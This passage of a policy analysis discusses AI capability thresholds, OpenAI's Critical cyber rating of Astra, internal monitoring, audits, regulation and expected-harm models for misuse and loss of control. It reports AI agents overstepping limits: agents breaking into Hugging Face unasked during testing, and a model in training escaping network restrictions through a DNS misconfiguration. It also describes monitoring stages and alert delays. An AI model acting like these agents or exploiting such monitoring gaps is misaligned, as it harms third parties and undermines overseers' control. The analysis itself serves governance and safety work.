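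Dividing by the number of characters would solve this, because both models would then score 0.20. Differences in training data would still distort the comparison, because a model trained on a lot of code similar to the test text would score better than an equally capable model trained on other material. According to Mint, Pachocki accepts that comparison is difficult but believes companies could find a way if they committed to being open about their scores.

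Even OpenAI's own scores may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they may not account for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. He suggests that companies begin by publishing the trend among their own models, which would be useful even if scores could not be compared between companies. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hopes that other companies will publish theirs.

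Perplexity becomes harder to interpret as models improve, because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach that score, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A small error in setting the ceiling would then matter much more than it does today. Perplexity also has no obvious human level, since an excellent programmer may be poor at guessing the next token of a program. Companies would need another test to measure how far a model is ahead of people.

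#### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's statement, outlines legislation with five principles. One, which resembles a ceiling, would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose abilities exceeded certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Anthropic would have to say how to measure those abilities. Mowshowitz complained that same day that the company preferred capability tests to perplexity but had not named a concrete alternative.

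Both proposals would let companies go further once their safeguards were good enough, but some critics want a fixed limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban would avoid arguments about whether safeguards are sufficient, but a court would still need a test for superintelligence. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

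Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. He compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction (quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Nobody would have to detect an acceleration before the wait took effect.

OpenAI's example of a Critical speed-up, from 20 weeks for each generation of models to four, shows how strong this brake could be. If each generation needed the full help of the one before, the wait would add to those four weeks:

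| Waiting period | Weeks for each generation | Speed compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 times |
| 14 days | 6 | 3.3 times |
| 60 days | 12.6 | 1.6 times |
| 90 days | 16.9 | 1.2 times |

Under these assumptions, even the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would keep a company below the five-times threshold, and a 60-day wait would keep it below double speed. Anthropic's wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

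A waiting period would slow progress less in practice, because a company could continue its research with older models during the wait and could make each generation a bigger improvement on the last. Regulators would also have to define which models are capable enough for the rule to apply, so a waiting period would still need a capability threshold.

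## What must a developer do after crossing each threshold, and who checks?

A developer that crosses a misuse threshold mainly has to control who can use the model and what help they can get from it. After crossing a research threshold, it has to protect the model from theft, supervise the AI agents working inside the company and perhaps slow down. Published frameworks broadly follow this division, but the strongest cyber abilities don't fit it, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might do so without a criminal asking it to. Outside checks are weak for both risks. The company that sets a threshold usually also decides whether a model has crossed it and whether the new safeguards are good enough.

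### What the frameworks require

A filter that blocks requests for attack code can stop a stranger, but it does nothing about an AI agent that quietly alters the training code for the next model. The companies therefore attach different safeguards to the two kinds of threshold:

| Developer | After crossing a misuse threshold | After crossing a research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Stronger security |
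| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans |
| Google DeepMind | Security level 2+, and acceptable remaining risk before external release | Security level 3 or 4, and acceptable remaining risk before high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic | For chemical and biological weapons, at least its existing filters, access controls and security; nothing for cyber | Work towards the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |

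The Anthropic row describes version 3.0 of the company's policy, from February 2026. Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold for automated AI research. Williams and Freund analyse version 3.0 for GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Some companies do not say in their policies when they would halt a model's release or development. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's survey of twelve policies, in which nine include conditions for halting release and eight include conditions for halting development.

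When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in 2025, it had not yet worked out which safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had worked them out. Most of the document dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the problem may have seemed distant, but it became urgent in August 2026.

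### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI, which has a cyber threshold, rated GPT-5.5 High and released it widely with safeguards, while a company without a cyber threshold held back a more capable model. OpenAI says it has built up three layers of safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High in cyber. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs automated classifiers to detect misuse, and reviews activity afterwards to find and disrupt attackers.

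Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the 32-step cyber range. Anthropic's policy required no cyber safeguards, but Scientific American reports that the company declined to release the model publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's choice of vetted access was probably more protective than public access with safety filters. By Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates, vetted access adds less than a hundredth as much harm, so it would still add much less even if those estimates contained large errors.

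A company can act cautiously without a threshold. But Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone a week later without breaking its policy, and a competitor in its position might have done so. A published threshold matters most when caution is expensive and the company is reluctant to exercise it.

A threshold would also help outsiders interpret a company's actions. Scientific American reports that sceptics see alarming announcements from Anthropic as business strategy, and notes that the company called for a pause days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Withholding a model can be both prudent and good publicity. If Anthropic had stated in advance which test result would lead it to withhold a model, sceptics could at least check whether it treated the next model the same way.

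### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Over the next few weeks it gathered stronger evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra*.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that, when a browser opened a single file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. That attack is much closer to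 the wording of the Critical threshold than a benchmark score alone would be.

OpenAI concluded that, during development as well as after release, it had to guard against attackers misusing the model and against the model carrying out an attack nobody had asked for. Because of the second danger, the response to Astra looks much like the response to a research threshold, although cyber is officially a misuse category.

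| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then pauses some of its most advanced training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI begins to monitor all use of Astra with tools, not only training and tests |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large reinforcement learning run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
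| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 20 September | A model in training gets past OpenAI's network restrictions, and OpenAI halts work on its strongest models |

The threshold was not the main reason for the two-week pause. *Path to Astra* links the pause to the break-in, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the early evidence about Astra as a reason for slowing down. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment in July, OpenAI might have trained Astra for longer under the weaker protections.

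Any rule that requires safeguards during development has a timing problem, because a company learns that a model is dangerous by testing it, and by then much of the training is over. To be safe, the company has to introduce safeguards before any training run that might produce such a model. OpenAI now does this in part. It monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a level below Critical.

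#### How the internal monitoring works

The monitoring has several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

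OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so most of the delay still comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

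The incident on 20 September showed that the protections still had flaws. IT之家 reports that the model gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI responded strongly, halting training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. But less than four weeks earlier, it had judged its new security requirements good enough to restart its large run.

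#### Who judged that Astra was safe to release?

OpenAI itself decided which safeguards Astra needed and whether the model's safeguards were sufficient. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Less than four weeks after suspecting that Astra was Critical, OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level and concluded that Astra's were sufficient. That conclusion may have been right, but OpenAI wrote the standard when it already had a model it wanted to release.

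Two of its results support the decision. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July break-in, planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, and switched off production safeguards for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

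The second result is a large improvement, but it comes from a test modelled on an incident that OpenAI had already studied. The company had since trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the result is only limited evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations. An outside tester could try situations that OpenAI had not thought of.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

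OpenAI has reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for vetted users, releasing GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. A rule against any use of Critical models would also have prevented these discoveries.

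### Safeguards for automated research

Clymer and colleagues recommend two sets of safeguards for automated research, each with its own threshold.

A company reaches Threshold One when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should have internal oversight in place, including a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. The oversight could also include limits on the computing power for each experiment.

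AI agents cross Threshold Two when they could rapidly improve to catastrophic abilities with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use to train a model. By that point, the company should tell its government quickly about new catastrophic risks, and should be able to protect its models from the best-resourced thieves and stop AI systems that try to copy themselves to outside computers.

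Anthropic's commitments in version 3.0 cover the same subjects but are mostly weaker:

| Recommendation of Clymer and colleagues | Nearest commitment in Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Understand how the company trains and tests its models | Non-binding roadmap goals that include alignment |
| Detect agents that misuse computing power | Describe its monitoring when a model reaches a separate threshold for sabotage |
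| Tell the government quickly about new catastrophic risks | Publish a risk report every three to six months, covering internal models that pose significant extra risk |
| Protect models against the best-resourced attackers | Maintain existing security; stronger security is only a recommendation for the whole industry |

Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the previous version required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that this requirement has been removed. Anthropic now recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" at the research threshold, but it does not promise to provide one regardless of what its competitors do. It also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not introduce adequate safeguards in time.

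Anthropic defends these changes by arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this, and they point out that the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar safeguards. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would probably break. But they also think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

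Anthropic also had a reason that applies to any threshold. When crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed. That incentive could influence judgements such as whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which is disputed. Milder consequences reduce the incentive, but then less happens when a model does cross. It would be better to keep the consequences and let someone outside the company decide whether the model has crossed.

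#### Slowing down without crossing a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed part of its work even though it maintained that its newest models had not crossed the research threshold. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wants to use the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and says it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate by January.

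The company has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety, security and similar work, with more than 100 others to follow. It now runs its most sensitive training on computers with tightly restricted access. Smaller research projects continue. The 14-day wait before a new model can help improve its successors is a trial. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

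These measures go further than anything version 3.0 required of Anthropic at its research threshold, and they address several of the weaknesses that Clymer and colleagues worry about. A six-week delay gives a company time to fix known problems, but it is short for the hardest of these weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most of their recommended practices would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that starts building defences against the most capable states only when it crosses a threshold will be years late.

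### What would an outside auditor need?

Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, which is one obstacle for outsiders. The evidence an auditor would need depends on the kind of threshold.

#### Failure rates for misuse

For misuse, an auditor needs to know how often the safeguards fail. To show that exposure is below the limit of about 1.5 per cent that Anterola and colleagues derive for cyber, a company would have to show how its safeguards work together. Suppose that vetting lets through 5 per cent of attackers, filters leave 40 per cent of the model's ability usable for attacks, and monitoring misses half of the misuse. If the company doesn't limit how much each user can do and nobody steals the model, exposure is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. If vetting lets through 10 per cent of attackers instead, exposure rises to 2 per cent, which is above the limit.

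Testing the vetting with only a few false identities would prove little. If the company rejected all of 20 false applications, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that vetting alone kept the rate below 1.5 per cent, the auditor would need to submit about 200 false applications and have all of them rejected. The false identities would also have to be as convincing as those a real criminal or spy would use.

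Filters need a different test, because attackers can try again. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the harmful requests in OpenAI's test, so 8.5 per cent got past the model's own refusals. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers that may block the answer or ban the account. An auditor should therefore measure how often a determined person gets useful help from the complete system, and how many attempts it takes.

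The auditor should also measure false alarms. A company could reach almost any target by blocking nearly everything, but that would give its customers a reason to move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

#### Internal records for research

For automated research, nearly all the useful evidence is inside the company:

| Evidence | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| Date on which each model became available to staff | Whether a delayed release makes progress look slower |
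| Computing power for training and experiments | Whether more chips explain a speed-up |
| Scores on the company's own benchmarks, including unreleased models | How fast models are improving now |
| Logs of which models worked on which projects | Whether AI contributed to the speed-up, and whether the company observed a waiting period |

The dates need precise definitions. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when training ends, but a company can usually run a model before its training is complete. If staff used an almost finished version for research on the next model, the company could follow the rule and still gain nearly all the speedup the rule is meant to prevent. An auditor would have to look at every saved version of the model and decide whether a small amount of extra training makes a new model or continues an old one.

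The auditor should choose which benchmarks count before seeing the results, so that a company can't leave out the ones on which its models have improved most. The auditor should also rerun at least some of them.

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 came close to such an audit. But METR was there with Anthropic's permission, and because of the redactions, readers have to take much of the evidence behind its conclusion on trust.

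OpenAI has shown that a company can publish more. When Pachocki released its perplexity figures, he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Mowshowitz quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. The release weakens the argument that such figures must always stay secret, though a single curve doesn't replace access to internal records.

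Anthropic's policy gives outsiders a limited role. Under version 3.0, a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. An independent reviewer examines a risk report only if it concerns a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly, which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. Checking procedures doesn't replace checking the company's conclusions about risk, because a company can follow every procedure and still misjudge the danger.

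### What can the law enforce?

Current laws mainly require companies to publish their safety rules, follow them and report problems. They don't set a common threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons or automated research.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds and how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, for example if a company doesn't follow its own framework. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

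New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

**The EU code of practice.** Signing the code is voluntary, and it describes one way to meet the binding duties in the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to evaluate a model, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market.

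The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million, which might well change a decision about a release. A fine of $1 million probably would not, although a public finding that a company had broken its safety rules could drive customers away.

The two state laws also depend on what each company chooses to promise. If a framework has a high or vague threshold, a prosecutor will struggle to show that the company ignored it. Precise thresholds make a company easier to hold to account, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague. Neither law lets officials stop a training run because a model has crossed a threshold.

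The quarterly summaries in California provide some of the disclosure that Clymer and colleagues recommend for automated research, but the company still assesses itself. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could test internal models continuously and interview technical staff, and that governments may need new powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it.

#### Proposals for stronger checks

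Amodei proposes some of these powers in his November essay. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. A government body or an approved third party would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, which would give them much of the evidence in the table above. According to Mynavi News, regulators could also extend the waiting period he proposes, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

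Such a law would address Anthropic's main objection to acting alone, because its American competitors would face the same rules. In early 2026, Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic believed its own reasoning about competition, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so, but its proposal is not binding, and the White House accord that supports embedded evaluators is voluntary.

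Critics doubt that these powers would be enough. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build. If that is right, a model could still be too dangerous to use even after auditors confirmed that the company had introduced every required safeguard.

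OpenAI has focused on what companies should measure. In September 2026, two months before Pachocki proposed perplexity, it called for common measures of AI self-improvement. These would let an auditor compare companies, which the present frameworks make difficult. But a body would also need the right to inspect the records and the power to act on the result. Anterola and colleagues accept that their own common thresholds would be enforceable only if such a body existed.

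## Could one model of expected harm cover both risks?

A single model could cover part of the harm from automated AI research. Faster research leaves developers and defenders less time to prepare for misuse, and analysts can express the lost time as extra expected harm. They can't yet quantify the harm from humans losing control of AI systems or from one company gaining too much power. If they added guesses about those harms to the misuse estimate, the guesses could easily make up most of the total. It is more practical to keep the two methods separate but connected, so that when AI progress speeds up, a company reviews all its misuse thresholds early.

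### Less time to prepare

Anterola and colleagues do not calculate how much harm the lost time would cause, but a simple example shows how someone could.

Suppose a company has two cyber thresholds. A model crosses the lower one when it can automate attacks on ordinary businesses, and the upper one when it can break into well-defended systems. The upper threshold is 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 16 points a year, roughly Anthropic's past rate, the company's models get from the lower threshold to the upper one in nine months. At five times that pace, they take less than two months.

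Whether this matters depends on how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose the company needs six months to build those for the upper threshold, and starts when a model crosses the lower one. At the normal pace it finishes three months early. At five times the pace, it goes 4.2 months without adequate safeguards:

gap = build time − time between thresholds (or zero, if the safeguards are ready in time)

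The expected-harm calculation can include this gap as a period of exposure. For the year after a model crosses the upper threshold:

expected harm = harm with safeguards + (gap in months ÷ 12) × (harm without safeguards − harm with safeguards)

Suppose misuse would cost $1 billion a year with the safeguards and $10 billion a year without them:

| Pace | Points a year | Months between thresholds | Months without safeguards | Expected harm in the first year |
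|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 | 9 | 0 | $1.00 billion |
| 2 times | 32 | 4.5 | 1.5 | $2.13 billion |
| 3 times | 48 | 3 | 3 | $3.25 billion |
| 5 times | 80 | 1.8 | 4.2 | $4.15 billion |

A company that does not know how fast it will progress could weight the rows by their probability. With a 70 per cent chance of the normal pace, 20 per cent of double that pace and 10 per cent of five times that pace, expected harm is $1.54 billion, about 50 per cent more than at the normal pace. This part of the harm from automated research therefore fits into the misuse model.

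In this example, there is a gap whenever progress is faster than 24 points a year, only 1.5 times the normal pace. A threshold set at five times the normal pace would trigger long after faster research had begun to increase the harm. But a company that could build its safeguards in one month would have no gap even at five times the normal pace, so no single factor suits every threshold.

Acceleration matters less for safeguards that take years to build. If a misuse safeguard took 24 months, the gap would be 15 months at the normal pace and about 22 months at five times that pace, so most of the gap would exist without any acceleration. The bigger problem at high speed is that the company would reach thresholds in quick succession. If it had a threshold every 12 points, it would cross three more in the six months it needed to build one set of safeguards.

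A developer can also wait to release a model until its safeguards are ready, since the gap leads to harm only if people can misuse the model before then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A company that always does this turns most of the gap into a delay. However, it can't make its competitors wait, and hospitals and software makers, which also need time to prepare, have only until the least careful company releases a comparable model.

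AI might also speed up work on the safeguards. If build time fell to a fifth too, six months would become 1.2 months and the gap would disappear. That is plausible for filters and software fixes, but less so for replacing old hospital equipment or testing a vaccine, which involve physical work and waiting. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much AI shortens build time.

The existing misuse models would also need substantial changes. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, researchers from SaferAI, the group behind the six-step method, accept that their models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. A commenter had pointed out that attacks might multiply once they became profitable and that heavy losses would lead defenders to invest more, but the models use fixed numbers and leave out these reactions. A joint model would have to include them, because its purpose is to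 show what happens when AI changes faster than people can respond.

### Harm without a human attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, although nobody had asked them to. Such cases do not fit the misuse formula well. For misuse, the number of attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by how many attempts each one makes. For an agent acting on its own, it depends on how much work the AI does and how often it goes wrong:

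attempts = copies running × tasks per copy × chance of a harmful attempt per task

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each does 5,000 tasks a year. If one task in a million leads to a harmful attempt, there will be five attempts a year. If the company buys more chips and runs 10,000 copies, there will be 50, even if the number of criminals stays the same. A more capable agent may also find more ways around its restrictions, which could raise both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

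Without AI, there would be no attempts of this kind, so analysts have no earlier record to adjust. They also cannot express the danger as a percentage increase, because the baseline is zero.

A company can count its AI agents and their tasks far more accurately than anyone can count criminals, but the chance that an agent will attempt harm is difficult to estimate. If an agent behaved well in all of 1,000 tests, the true rate of harmful attempts could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At five million tasks a year, that would allow up to 15,000 attempts. Even this upper limit assumes that the tests resemble real work. Copies of the same model also share its flaws, so harmful attempts may come in large groups.

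For an ordinary break-in, analysts could combine this new estimate of attempts with the damage figures from the cyber model, since a hospital loses the same records whoever attacks it. They have much less research to draw on for an AI system that escapes and keeps running. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive without help) as subjects that needed more research. Neither yet met OpenAI's criteria for setting thresholds, and the company was still working out how they might lead to harm.

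### Attempts to quantify loss of control

Experts do not agree on what counts as loss of control. A researcher who modelled this risk at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 calls the concept "quite slippery" in *Engineering a Safer World*. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two influential definitions. The European Union's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that resisted shutdown for three days before staff stopped it could meet the European definition but probably not the other, so the probability of losing control could differ enormously depending on which definition is used.

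Murray and colleagues designed their six-step method to cover both misuse and loss of control, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The SaferAI researchers say in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that they are pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature" for loss of control, so they are not simply extending their nine numerical models of cyberattacks to this risk.

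Some analysts have nevertheless calculated a probability by listing threats, such as an AI system that hides its real goals, and guessing how likely each one is by 2070. They multiply each guess by the estimated chance that every safeguard against that threat fails, and add up the results. For six threats, the total is about 13 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11 to 14.

That interval is much too narrow. The calculation varies each guess independently, so guesses that are too high tend to cancel out guesses that are too low. But experts who are too optimistic about one safeguard may be too optimistic about all of them. The same model gives about 4 per cent with every input at the favourable end of its range, and about 30 per cent with every input at the unfavourable end. Malicious misuse is one of the six threats and contributes about a fifth of the total, so anyone who added this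 estimate to a misuse model would risk counting some harm twice.

Testing for warning signs may be more useful. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a score for loss-of-control risk and checks whether it predicts failures in contained tests, where AI systems might develop beyond their authorised limits, sabotage other agents, pursue hidden goals or work together to get around restrictions. If the score is reliable, a company could use it to decide which of two models needs closer supervision.

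To turn such a score into expected harm, analysts would also need to know how often similar situations arise in real use and how much damage would follow. *Dark Speculation* (2025) explains why the damage is hard to estimate. Even a simple model of total losses needs a range of possible damage for each event, and analysts can't supply that range without some idea of what the event would look like.

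### How one guess can decide the total

Suppose analysts add loss of control to Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $68 billion a year for cyber misuse. They assume that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and then have to choose its yearly probability:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected harm from loss of control | Total with cyber misuse | Share due to loss of control |
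|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $69 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $78 billion | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $168 billion | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | $1,000 billion | $1,068 billion | 94% |

In the last row, halving the cyber estimate would reduce the total by only about 3 per cent. Better data on ransomware would hardly change the result, which would depend on a probability that experts can't agree on. A company could also make almost any safeguard look worthwhile or pointless by choosing a different row.

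Concentration of power is harder still to include, because it has no obvious unit of measurement. IFP, an American think tank, worries that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company keeps for itself and those the public can use. The company might then gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. An analyst could estimate how much money the company would make, but much of the harm would be other people's loss of influence over decisions that affect them. IFP considers both concentration of power and loss of control hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

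A supporter of the joint model can reply that leaving out loss-of-control risks amounts to setting them to zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. This is a good reason not to present the misuse total as the whole risk. But a company can avoid that mistake by reporting loss of control separately, with its own range and limit, instead of adding it to the expected harm from phishing. The estimates may also improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a priority.

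### An early review of every misuse threshold

A company can use the connection between speed and misuse without calculating a combined total. It could adopt a rule with four steps:

1. Measure the speed of progress every two months, including models that are not yet public.
2. If progress is clearly faster than the past trend, estimate how soon a model will cross each misuse threshold at the new speed.
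3. Compare that time with the time needed to build and test the safeguards.
4. Where there is too little time, start building immediately, and hold back the next model if the safeguards are late.

The company would also have to test its models more often. If it tests every six months and its models gain 16 points a year, they improve by 8 points between tests. At five times that pace, they would improve by 40 points, enough to pass several thresholds unnoticed. To keep the gain between tests at 8 points, the company would have to test about every five weeks.

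Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, proposes something similar but stricter. Software progress, which excludes gains from more computing power, counts as dangerous at three times the 2020–23 pace, and twice that pace is the warning sign. A company that makes three years of progress in 18 months should pause at least temporarily while it finds out whether AI is the cause and whether progress will slow down again. If AI is plausibly responsible, the pause should continue until strong protective measures are in place.

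A review is much less disruptive than a pause, so a company could start one at a lower rate of progress and without first establishing the cause. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, a trigger of 1.5 times the past rate would have led Anthropic to hold a review when it released Claude Opus 4.6, two months before Claude Mythos Preview. The jump covered only 73 days and might have been a fluke, but in that case Anthropic would only have held an unnecessary review. However, the company had no cyber threshold to review. An early review can't make up for a missing threshold, although it might lead someone to notice the gap.

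The rule also requires a rough estimate of how far away each threshold is. For biological weapons, nobody knows at what index score a model could seriously help an attacker. Cyber ability may improve faster than the general index. A company should therefore use the index to decide when to hold a review, and tests in each area to decide what to do. The review should also cover how the company monitors its own agents, because they may be doing more of the work as research speeds up.

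A sudden acceleration could still leave too little time to respond. As a backup, Forethought suggests testing whether a model can do AI research tasks by itself. For example, if it can't complete five out of ten such tasks, the company might argue that the model won't greatly speed up research. The tasks would have to be easy enough that a model that could greatly speed up research could not plausibly fail them.

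If the review finds a gap, the company can build safeguards faster, slow its progress or do both. IFP proposes giving companies incentives, when automated research exceeds an agreed risk threshold, to move staff and computing power into safety research, stronger defences and wider use of existing AI. In the earlier example, a company progressing at five times the normal pace has a gap of 4.2 months. If it slowed to three times the normal pace and used the freed resources to build the safeguards in three months instead of six, it would have no gap.
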